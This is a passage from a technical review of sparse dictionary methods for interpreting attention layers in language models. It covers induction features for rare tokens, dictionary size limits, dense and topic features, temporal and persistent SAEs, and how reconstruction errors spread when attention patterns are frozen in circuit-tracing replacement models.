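The second comparison was quantitative. It used an encoder trained purely as part of an SAE and a separate decoder trained afterward to move the encoder's features through single heads, so the movement task had no influence on the features. Compared with single-head transcoders, which learn features for the movement task, this model did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high. Everywhere else it was about equal or substantially worse, and its features attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings.

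Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where a head attends and what information it moves are probably coupled. But part of the gap could arise because an SAE also uses features to represent information that never moves to another token, which would put it at a disadvantage even if the two were independent.

Coupling in this sense allows different features to determine where a head attends and what it writes. Friedman and colleagues imagine an output feature that is active when the previous word is an adjective. Position would determine where the head attends, and meaning would determine what it writes. Their rules assume that the same input features matter for both, which they list as a weakness.

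Luger and colleagues found a separation of this kind in a head that follows rhymes. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest query-side feature represented the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the strongest key-side feature represented a line break after the same sound. But the head's output was mainly a prediction of a line break, just as if it had copied one after an ordinary repeated word. A dictionary could reconstruct that prediction perfectly without containing anything about rhyme.

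## Rare tokens and copying

The most studied copying operation in language models is induction. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head at the second A attends to B and copies it, which makes B a likely prediction. For example, once "Harry Potter" has occurred, an induction head at the next "Harry" predicts "Potter". The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that writes, at each token, which token came before it. This lets the query at the second "Harry" match the key at "Potter".

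The same operation works for any pair of tokens. If the head puts weight a on token B, its output is roughly

a × v_B = a × x_B W_V,

where x_B is the residual stream at B, and the value matrix W_V is the same whatever B is. A sparse dictionary has no entry for "apply W_V to the attended token". Its entries are fixed directions, so it tends to list the results of copying one by one.

Suppose copying "cat" produces (1, 0), copying "dog" produces (0, 1) and copying "fox" produces (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature can be active, the dictionary needs three directions to reconstruct all three outputs exactly. With only the first two, the best reconstruction of "fox" is "dog" at strength 0.8, which leaves 36% of the squared length as error. If two features can be active, 0.6 × "cat" + 0.8 × "dog" reconstructs "fox" exactly, but anyone reading the features would conclude that the head had copied both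 "cat" and "dog".

### The "board" feature

Kissane and colleagues examined one induction feature in detail. It comes from an SAE with about 16,000 entries, trained on z in the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L. The feature is active on a token that came before "board" earlier in the text, such as "black" when "blackboard" has already appeared.

To test how specific the feature is, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that detects this pattern and compared it with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but many weak ones did not. Some of these were looser forms of the pattern, which the rule missed. They also expect some interference between directions that aren't orthogonal, and they suspect that the dictionary is too small, so that concepts without their own feature activate other features, as "fox" did in the toy example.

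They also ruled out two other interpretations of the feature. In repeated random text, it was active only where "board" came next, so it isn't a general induction feature. It was inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" without having seen it, but became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. Deleting the feature raised the model's loss, and 82% of the increase was on tokens where "board" was the correct prediction.

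In a million tokens, they found 68 false negatives, where the text matched the rule but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in each, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token. In one example, computer code contains "onBoardUpdate" followed by names such as "onChallengeAdd" and "onOfferAdd", so there are several candidates to copy after a later "on".

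If that explanation is right, the head attended elsewhere and z contained little or nothing about "board", so these are not reconstruction failures. But the check relied on reading the text. Looking up how much attention "board" received at those 68 tokens would settle this. The count of 68 is also hard to turn into an error rate, because they don't say how many of the million tokens matched the rule.

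### One entry per vocabulary item

Kissane and colleagues then searched the same SAE for other features of the form "this token is next by induction". They found 586 features, about 5% of the live features, that had at least 60% of their decoder weight in the layer's main induction head. For the token that each feature promotes most, they tested whether the feature stayed inactive just before the token's first appearance and became active when the same lead-in recurred. Of the 586 features, 450 passed on more than 60% of examples, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little decoder weight in this head. The confirmed features therefore make up about 4% of live features, although the selection would have missed features that rely mainly on other heads.

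The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the 450 confirmed features cover less than 1% of it. Kissane and colleagues warn that if many families need one feature per vocabulary item, SAEs may have to be extremely wide.

A rough count shows the scale of the problem. In GPT-2 Small, they also found features for tokens that repeat an earlier one, features that predict a particular name from the context, and features that suppress a token that has already appeared. Induction, repetition and suppression could each require an entry for every token:

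| Model | One behaviour (vocabulary size) | Three behaviours | Entries in public attention dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 50,000 | about 150,000 | 24,576 or 49,152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 128,000 | about 385,000 | about 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | about 768,000 | about 16,000 to 131,000 |

Only the larger Llama dictionary could hold even one complete family, and that would use all its entries. Dead features leave even less room. Wang and colleagues found that the share of dead features rose from 42% in the smallest dictionary they tested to 67% in the largest, for attention outputs at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with 64 features active per token. If two-thirds of 128,000 entries were dead, about 43,000 would remain, a third of the vocabulary.

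The count is an upper limit because the behaviours need not all occur in the same layer, and a model may never learn to copy many of its rarest tokens. Tokens can also share an entry. Each Lorsa head writes a single direction, and some heads are for one token while others are for a group. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list an induction head for "ve", one for last names, one for abbreviations and one for Italian text. Sharing reduces the number of entries needed but loses detail. For example, a last-name direction can indicate that a last name comes next, but its strength can't identify which of thousands of names it is. If z contains the name, the rest of the information has to appear in other features or in the reconstruction error.

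The GELU-2L dictionary recovered 87% of the loss despite covering so little of the vocabulary. The layer does many things besides induction, and the tokens it copies most often may well be among the 450 covered. The count alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a dictionary loses on average, though it is more useful for judging which tokens the dictionary may fail to capture.

### How often a copying feature is active

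Under the size limit from the first section, an entry's value is its feature's frequency times that feature's mean squared strength. An induction feature's frequency is how often there is an earlier B to copy, which is lower than the frequency of B itself.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common item has frequency c/k. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the frequencies add up to one if c is about 0.088. The 10,000th most common token then makes up one token in 114,000. If there is a chance to copy it in one of every ten appearances, its induction feature is active on one token in 1.14 million, or nearly 900 times in a billion training tokens.

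An equally strong feature for some kind of context might be active on one token in 10,000. Its dictionary entry would then reduce the total squared error 114 times as much as the induction feature's entry. To match that, the induction feature would have to be √114 ≈ 11 times as strong, and the one for the 50,000th most common token would have to be about 24 times as strong.

The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If tokens occurred independently, copying would be far rarer. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, where a token has about 64 others before it on average. The chance that the 10,000th most common token is among them would be 64/114,000, or about 0.06%. Even if every repeat allowed copying, that token's induction feature would be active only about five times in a billion tokens.

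Real text is much more repetitive than that. A surname that is rare overall may occur thirty times in an article about someone with that name, so a rare name may have a higher copying rate than an ordinary word of the same frequency. Short training sequences lower copying rates, because they exclude every repeat more than 128 tokens back.

Training and evaluation practices also work against rare copying features. For GELU-2L and GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues periodically reset features that were active extremely rarely. They also counted any feature that was not active at least once in 100,000 inputs as dead and excluded it from their interpretability ratings. If an input is a single token, a perfect induction feature for the 10,000th most common token would have counted as dead.

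### Narrow and wide operations

The listing problem would be easier if attention operations came in two distinct kinds. Narrow operations would each move one fixed piece of information, as in a skip-trigram, where an earlier token and the current one together predict a particular next token. Wide operations, such as induction, would move whatever the attended token contained. A dictionary could then use single directions for narrow operations and a block of many dimensions for each wide one. In GPT-2 Small, a block would need no more than 64 dimensions to hold everything a head can copy, whatever the vocabulary size, because each head's slice of z has only 64 numbers.

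Jermyn and colleagues looked for these two kinds with their multi-token transcoders, which give each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Features with the same mixture move information between the same tokens, so they can differ only in what they move. Since each feature writes one direction, a wide operation should appear as a large cluster of features with nearly identical mixtures. Induction features clustered this way, and other clusters seemed to involve delimiters or the current token's place in a sentence.

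Jermyn and colleagues found no separate populations when they grouped the features with k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. If the two kinds were distinct, there would be many small clusters and a few large ones, with little in between. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law for every number of clusters they tried, over a range of several orders of magnitude. Features that extend across layers might have hidden a separation, so they repeated the analysis with an SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and got much the same result.

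Operations may form a continuum in how much of the residual stream they move. Some induction features may move large parts of it and others smaller parts, and some relatives of skip-trigrams may move several dimensions at once. One-dimensional features would then suit the narrowest operations and fit wider ones increasingly poorly, with no natural point at which to switch to blocks. A dictionary that allowed blocks would need to learn their sizes.

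The evidence for a continuum is indirect, however, because the clusters consist of learned features. If an operation can copy 50,000 tokens, its cluster includes only the tokens that have a learned feature, and the rarest probably have none. A cluster of 200 features also spans at most 64 dimensions if all of them depend on one 64-dimensional head. Two distinct kinds of operation, narrow and wide, could therefore produce a smooth range of cluster sizes if the wide ones differed in how many of their results were common enough to have a feature.

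### Error measured against token frequency

Because of the size limit, reconstruction should be worse for rare tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested this in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small rather than at an attention output. They fed the model a start marker followed by a single token and calculated the squared error of a public SAE at layers 5, 8 and 11. The error fell as the token's frequency in the training text rose. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens. Common tokens tended to have their own feature, while less common ones shared a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

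These inputs contain no context, so the experiment measures how well the SAE reconstructs a token's identity. It doesn't measure the error on the same token in an ordinary sentence.

Dooms and Wilhelm also propose a remedy, which is to add a lookup table with one learned vector per vocabulary item:

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + T(t),

where t is the current token and T(t) its entry in the table. The table supplies the token's usual vector, which leaves the features free to represent context. At the same reconstruction error, SAEs with a table used about 25% fewer active features. Inserting their reconstructions into the larger Pythia-1.4B also raised its loss by less than inserting those of ordinary SAEs, although both kinds had relatively little training.

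The same table would not solve the induction problem. At the second "Harry", the current token is "Harry", but z contains a copy of "Potter". A table for attention outputs would have to look up the tokens each head attended to and weight their entries by the attention pattern, so it would need the recorded pattern as an input. For the same reason, anyone measuring how an attention dictionary's error varies with token frequency should use the frequency of the copied token. Using the current token's frequency would group "Harry" followed by a common surname with "Harry" followed by a rare one. No study seems to have made this measurement for attention outputs.

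Two other studies relate frequency to whether a feature exists, rather than to reconstruction error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. For 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), they then compared how often each word occurred in text with whether it had a feature.

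In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one in 12 million. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to be more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

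The GELU-2L dictionary had roughly 12,000 live features, so the rule puts the threshold near one token in 12,000. Under the assumptions above, only the 100 or so most common tokens would then have an induction feature, but Kissane and colleagues confirmed 450. A copying rate of a little under one in two, instead of one in ten, would account for the difference. The rule comes from another site in a much larger model, so agreement within a factor of five is about as much as one could expect.

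A reconstruction may still preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their 60% figure therefore shows that some boroughs lack their own feature, but it is an inference that information about those boroughs is lost.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted residual-stream features that respond to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, a strict definition gave 364 such features, and a looser one that also admits word fragments gave 7,171, only about 14% of the vocabulary. About two-thirds of the features in the strict group responded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency, 2.5 times the share in the comparison group, and Cho and colleagues rejected a model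 in which features are allotted in proportion to frequency. The most common words may each have several features for different contexts, in which case none of them would count as the feature for that word.

### Copying names in GPT-2 Small

The indirect object task, which uses sentences about John and Mary, provides the closest thing to a measurement of loss in attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues replaced z with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference. It stayed close to its original value in layers 1 to 6 and dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In the last layers it increased, but the KL divergence was relatively high, which suggests that the reconstructions disturbed the predictions instead of improving them.

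They suspect that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need many rarely active features, one for each name, such as "the name X is next". They also suggest that the late dictionaries lack features for heads that suppress copying. Those heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to copy, so the missing features would explain why the difference increased.

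The loss was measured at the right site, but its cause is a guess. Two results are evidence against a simple shortage of dictionary entries. The dictionary for layer 7 had twice as many entries as the one for layer 6 and still did worse. The dictionary for layer 0 also did badly, although that layer's role in this task is to detect repeated tokens, a general feature that should be easy to learn. Running the same test separately on common and rare names would show whether frequency is responsible. If it is, the late-layer damage should grow as the names become rarer, while layers 1 to 6 should change little.

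## Features active on most tokens

A dictionary can also lose signals that are far from rare, if they are so weak that the budget per token excludes them.

### A weak signal on 80% of tokens

Take a TopK dictionary that keeps k = 20 features per token, and two signals in orthogonal directions. One has strength 1 on 80% of tokens, and the other has strength 10 on one token in a thousand. Their mean squared strengths are

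0.8 × 1² = 0.8 and 0.001 × 10² = 0.1.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses this measure for a feature's importance, and by it the weak, common signal is eight times as important.

Suppose the encoder keeps only the 20 strongest features on each token, and 95% of tokens have at least 20 other features stronger than 1. The encoder can then keep the weak, common signal on at most the remaining 5% of tokens. If the signal is as common there as elsewhere, a dictionary entry for it reduces the error by at most 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The strong, rare signal is nearly always in the top 20, so an entry for it reduces the error by about 0.1. Using the last free entry for the rare signal therefore reduces the error more, even though the common signal has eight times the energy.

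The offset b can recover part of the loss, because it doesn't count towards k. The weak signal's average strength is 0.8. If b includes 0.8 along the signal's direction, the reconstruction is 0.2 too low on the 80% of tokens that have the signal and 0.8 too high on the others. The squared error falls from 0.8 to

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

A signal with constant strength s on a share p of tokens has an average energy of ps² per token. The offset removes p²s² of this, which is a share p of the energy, and leaves p(1 − p)s². It therefore removes 99% of the energy of a signal on 99% of tokens, but only half the energy of a signal on half of tokens. Variation in strength adds to the remainder. For a signal on 80% of tokens, the offset leaves 0.16 if the strength is always 1, but 0.36 if the strength is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. If a signal's positive and negative values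 average to zero, the offset removes nothing.

The remaining 0.16 is still more than the total energy of the strong, rare signal, but losing it would be hard to notice in a fidelity score. If the activation's total variance is 40, losing this 0.16 adds 0.4 percentage points to the FVU, and losing fifty such signals would add 20.

### Artefacts or real signals

When a dense signal is strong enough, SAEs do learn features for it. Researchers disagree about whether such features should be there.

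One view is that features active on most tokens are undesirable products of training. Gemma Scope 2's penalty on frequent features fits this view. In the residual stream, McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version that eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. In their automated tests on residual-stream SAEs for the 1B model, frequent features were slightly harder to interpret, which gives some support to this choice.

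However, a penalty on features doesn't remove the signal from the activation. In the example above, the dictionary could set the offset to the signal's full strength and use two features pointing the opposite way, each active on half of the tokens where the signal is missing, or 10% of all tokens. The reconstruction could be perfect, but the features would represent two kinds of absence of the signal. Alternatively, the signal could end up in the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues report the frequencies after the penalty but not how much the penalty changed the error, so their results don't distinguish these outcomes.

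Sun and colleagues defend the other view, that dense features reflect signals in the model, and directly criticise such penalties. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both papers, so the two groups overlap. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

In their main test, they trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense features span. They then set the activations' components in this subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. The new SAE had almost no dense features, while the control SAE still had many. Dictionaries with about 16,000 and 33,000 entries gave the same result. The number of dense features also levelled off early in training.

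Dense features should have reappeared in the new SAE if training produced them from any activations it received. The test is therefore good evidence that they depend on a particular part of the activation, but weaker evidence that each one represents a single signal. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense features are also active together so often that a different set of directions in the same subspace could reconstruct that part of the activation about equally well, and sparsity gives little reason to prefer either set.

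Many dense features come in opposed pairs. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a signal that ranges from −2 to 2 along a line, one for the positive values and one for the negative. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder weights by that of their decoder weights, and scored each feature by its highest product with any other. Two features with similarities of −0.95 on both measures have a product of 0.90. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with both TopK and JumpReLU. A pair uses two dictionary entries but usually only one of the active features allowed on each token.

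Another group of dense features points in nearly the same direction as the offset b or nearly the opposite direction. We would expect this if b supplied a signal's average and the features corrected it on individual tokens, but Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What the dense features do

Besides the features for position, Sun and colleagues identified five kinds:

| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
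|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| Context-binding | which topic of the current text is active | middle layers |
| Nullspace | how uncertain the next-token prediction is | near the output |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | last layer |
| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most, with no clear meaning | many layers |

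The context-binding features are hard to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one meaning. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer; in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other and used a second language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that changed the judgement most often, the judgement was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The direction may represent whatever topic is current, or an abstract property that is hard to name. In either case, we could not identify the topic from the activation without the text.

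Nullspace features lie largely in directions that hardly affect the scores of individual next tokens. They can still affect predictions because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, so a larger component in these directions shrinks the other components. Removing one pair of these features made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation fixed. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all features were nullspace features, but they made up 40% of the dense ones.

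These results come only from the residual stream and explain fewer than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues did not test attention outputs, and their findings may not apply there because an attention layer does not have to write to the dense directions.

### Candidates in attention outputs

A histogram of feature frequencies for z or the attention output would show how common dense features are there. The frequency plot for Gemma Scope 2 covers only residual-stream SAEs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the whole release used the penalty on frequent features, so its SAEs for z are poorly suited to finding dense ones. SAEs trained without such a penalty would be more informative. Researchers can run public SAEs on ordinary text and count how often each feature activates.

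Features for a passage's topic are among the better-documented candidates for being active on most tokens. The GELU-2L SAE for z has one for text about pets. Kissane and colleagues compared it with a rule that marks every token after a word such as "dog" or "canine", and the rule marked nearly all the tokens where the feature was strongly active. Such features often stay active for almost the whole context, with no clear end. A single attention head can compute one by attending to earlier relevant words. For activations above 2, pet-related source tokens accounted for over 90% of the variance in the pet feature's direct feature attribution.

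Local context features stay active over shorter spans of text. One in the same SAE is active in questions that start with "Which" and raises the score of a question mark. It draws on three heads that each account for more than 10% of the variance and mostly move information from "Which".

He et al. found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B with Lorsa. Some Lorsa heads attend to a keyword from all later tokens. One responds to words related to the presidency, and others to alcohol addiction, medication instructions or terms of service. Based on inspecting examples, they hypothesize that these heads, which they call thematic anchors, keep a topic available so that later predictions use suitable vocabulary and sentence structure. They don't report how often the heads are active or how removing them affects predictions.

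Unlike the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied, topic features can be active on every token of a passage and still be rare overall. If one text in a hundred is about pets, a feature that is active throughout those texts and nowhere else has a frequency of 1%. A penalty on features with frequencies above 10% wouldn't affect it. The offset can't help either, since it would remove only 1% of the signal's energy.

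The limit on active features per token affects topic features. The GELU-2L dictionary has about 12 active features per token on average, so a topic feature takes up about a twelfth of that number on every token of its passage. Several weak topic signals, such as subject, language and tone, could easily fall below the cut-off. Lorsa has the same limit, because a topic head has to be among the most active heads at each later token, even if the topic came from a single keyword.

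The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, however, so Kissane and colleagues' results do not show whether the features active for "almost the whole context" would stay active for thousands of tokens.

### Encoding a passage one token at a time

A topic that lasts for 200 tokens is simple to describe by where it starts and ends. An ordinary SAE has to represent it 200 times, and each activation counts towards L0 as if it were new information.

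Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a mismatch of probabilities. Minimising squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable features under some prior, a set of assumptions about which activations are likely. Because the penalties for different tokens simply add up, the prior multiplies:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ Π exp(−λR(fₜ)),

where fₜ holds the feature activations at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. The prior treats tokens as independent.

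Suppose a feature is active with probability 0.01 on each token. If tokens are independent, the probability of 200 active tokens in a row is 0.01²⁰⁰, or about 1,330 bits of information. If an active feature instead has a 99% chance of staying active on the next token, the probability is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0014, or about 10 bits. The SAE's objective cannot reward this shorter description. Training also usually discards token order. For example, Kissane and colleagues shuffled their activations so that each training step would not consist of closely related ones.

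Lubana and colleagues found strong dependence between tokens in the hidden states of two language models. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would cover only 22% of evenly spread variance. The number of dimensions that the activations occupy also grew as the text went on, which is a problem for a dictionary that allows the same number of active features at every token.

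More direct evidence about the reconstruction error comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They first measured how much of a feature's signal remains τ tokens after the feature is active:

R(τ) = (average at τ − overall average) / (average when active − overall average).

The quantity averaged is the activation's component along the feature's direction. If this component averages 5 when the feature is active, 3 ten tokens later, and 1 overall, then R(10) = (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the signal faded more slowly in real documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, and the rate of fading varied widely between features.

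They then took an ordinary SAE's reconstruction and added the features from τ tokens earlier, each with a fitted weight wᵢ:

x̂ₜ + Σ wᵢ fᵢ(t − τ) dᵢ.

The addition reduced the error on new text, especially for recent tokens. It did not help when the earlier features came from shuffled documents. The weights were mostly positive, so part of the error points along the directions of features that were active shortly before. We would expect this if a signal remained in the activation but became too weak for the encoder to keep. The result would look similar if the encoder consistently underestimated features that were still active, though the SAEs used a variant of TopK, which should cause little shrinkage.

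The same thing should happen in z, because neighbouring tokens whose heads attend to the same earlier words receive similar weighted sums. But neither paper measured it there.

### Separate parts for dense and slow signals

The simplest remedy for the weak signal in the first example is to exempt its direction u from the sparsity rule:

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + (x · u)u.

The last term reconstructs the signal exactly and adds one number per token. The designer has to limit how many directions are exempted, because exempting all of them would copy the activation without explaining it.

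Transcoders can include a much larger dense part, because their input and target are different vectors. McDougall and colleagues add a full linear map from an MLP layer's input to its predicted output, which leaves the sparse features to represent the rest. This lowered FVU at a given L0, but the map is a large matrix that doesn't divide its contribution into features a person could name.

Other methods separate signals by how quickly they change. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. A learned attention module computes the predictable part from earlier activations, using the current activation as the query. An ordinary SAE encodes the remainder, so only the novel part has to be sparse.

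In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations on web text as well as the best ordinary SAE did, and both explained 79% of the variance. Its predictable part matched the slowly changing half of the activations more closely than ordinary SAEs did, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.35 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed between events. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

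The predictable part made up about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, so much of it is probably close to constant. Lubana and colleagues define the method without an offset b, so some of this part may be an average that an ordinary SAE captures in b without using any features.

The predictable part is also harder to interpret than the novel part, which gives the usual list of features with examples. The predictable part has no limit on how many entries are active, and Lubana and colleagues mostly study it by comparing whole tokens with one another. Training can also fail. In Llama models, the novel part often dominated the predictable part until they changed the novel part's sparsity rule.

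*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps both kinds of information sparse. The method assigns a fixed share of the features to high-level information and trains them to have similar activations on nearby tokens. Luo and colleagues object that the designer has to decide in advance how many features should change slowly. In their persistent SAE, each feature learns its own rate:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

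Here aₜ is the feature's sparse activation at token t, hₜ is the value the decoder uses, and λ is now the feature's persistence instead of a penalty. With λ = 0, an activation of 10 contributes 10 on that token and nothing afterwards. With λ = 0.9, it contributes 1 on that token and 0.35 ten tokens later, even if the feature doesn't activate again.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then predict the feature's activations from that description. For persistent features, "slow" means the 1% with the highest λ and "fast" means the half with the lowest λ. For the temporal SAE, "slow" means the high-level group and "fast" means the remaining features.

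| Method | Variance explained | L0 | Score, all features | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | 73% | 19.7 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Temporal SAE | 70% | 19.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 22.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The persistent SAE matches the ordinary one on reconstruction, with slightly more active features. This count of active features (L0) includes only new activations, but the decoder also uses values carried over from earlier tokens. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 values per token, the persistent SAE's reconstruction stayed within the range of the ordinary SAEs.

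Slow features may be easier to understand than their lower score suggests. The test used the activations aₜ, which for slow features are relatively common on punctuation and conjunctions, while the topic information builds up in hₜ. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text, a linear classifier using the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with the subject labels. So the slow features together contain information about the subject, even where a short description of a single feature predicts its activations less well.

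There are no published results for these temporal methods on attention outputs, where gradual decay may be a poor fit. A head computes a new attention pattern at every token, so information about a topic can disappear from its output at one token and return at full strength at the next. A persistent feature with a high λ can only fade and build up again slowly.

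## How errors grow when attention patterns are frozen or approximated

When a researcher inserts a reconstruction into a model, every later layer receives a residual stream that contains the reconstruction error. An attention layer can pass this error on in two ways. It carries the error to other tokens through the value vectors, and the error also alters queries and keys, which can change where the heads attend. Freezing the attention patterns prevents only the second effect.

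### How one head passes on an error

Let δⱼ be the change that the reconstruction makes to the residual stream at token j (the reconstruction error with its sign reversed). If we ignore normalisation, the value at token j changes by

dvⱼ = δⱼW_V,

and the score between query token i and token j changes by

ds_ij = (δᵢW_Q · kⱼ + qᵢ · δⱼW_K) / √d_h.

This leaves out a product of the two errors, which is negligible when both are small.

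The attention weight is A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₗ exp(s_il). Raising one score increases that token's numerator and every token's denominator, so differentiating gives

dA_ij = A_ij (ds_ij − Σₗ A_il ds_il).

A token therefore gains weight only if its score error is above the head's average, where each token counts according to its weight. The head outputs oᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij vⱼ, so the product rule gives

doᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij dvⱼ + Σⱼ A_ij (ds_ij − Σₗ A_il ds_il) vⱼ.

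The first sum is the value part and the second is the pattern part. Freezing the pattern sets every dA_ij to zero, which removes the second sum and leaves the first unchanged.

The pattern part equals Σⱼ A_ij ds_ij (vⱼ − oᵢ). It is zero if every score has the same error ds_ij, or if all the attended tokens have the same value vⱼ. It is large if the errors favour tokens whose values differ from the head's original output oᵢ.

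A head with scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an error lowers the first score by one point, the weights become equal. With values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output moves from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.50, 0.50), even though neither value contains an error. The formula predicts a shift of 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20, slightly less than the true 0.23, because it is exact only for very small errors. Pattern errors do the most damage when the weights are nearly equal. With scores of 5 and 0, the same one-point error would move the first weight only from 0.993 to 0.982.

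For the value part, a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens averages the errors in their values. If these errors have length 1 and are independent, the squared length of their average is 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01, so the head passes on an error of length 0.1. If every token has the same error, the average still has length 1. A common component that makes up only a quarter of each error's squared length still dominates the average, which then has length √(0.25 + 0.75/100) ≈ 0.51.

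The tokens of a passage could easily share an error if a dictionary misses a weak topic signal on all of them. A later head that averages over the passage would remove most of the unrelated errors but keep the shared one.

Errors in the query don't average out in the same way either, because all of token i's attention scores use the same query. A single error in that query can shift attention towards or away from every token whose key points in a particular direction.

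The residual stream also keeps each error while later layers add their own. If 18 layers each add an error of length 1, the total has length √18 ≈ 4.2 when the errors are unrelated, and 18 when they all point the same way. These figures ignore how later layers transform earlier errors, which can make the total larger or smaller.

### Local replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines frozen attention patterns with a correction for reconstruction error. The method replaces MLP layers, not attention layers, so the errors it corrects are in MLP outputs. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

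To study a prompt, they build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide.
2. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and hold the recorded quantities fixed.
3. At every token and layer, they add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the attribution graph as error nodes.

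The result exactly matches the original model's activations and predictions on that prompt. Step 3 guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence of the transcoder's quality. The result would match even if the transcoder always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then contain the whole MLP output.

Freezing attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a source feature has strength 2, the head's recorded attention weight is 0.73, and the head's OV circuit maps the source feature onto the target with a factor of 1.5. The source contributes 2 × 0.73 × 1.5 = 2.19 to the target's input, and doubling its strength doubles the contribution. If the attention weight changed with the source's strength, no fixed factor would describe the connection. In the frozen model, a feature's input before its threshold is applied is the sum of all such contributions.

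An error node can contribute to later features but has no inputs in the graph, so tracing a computation backwards stops when it reaches one.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement model without the corrections and with attention patterns free to change. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They tested only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still cites roughly this figure. The gap between 50% and an exact match indicates how much the prompt-specific corrections and frozen quantities contribute.

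### What fails after an intervention

The recorded quantities are correct only for the original run. Suppose token 1 has a feature that adds 1 to its attention score and 1 to its value. The scores are 1 and 0, and the values are 2 and 4, so the head outputs

0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 4 = 2.54.

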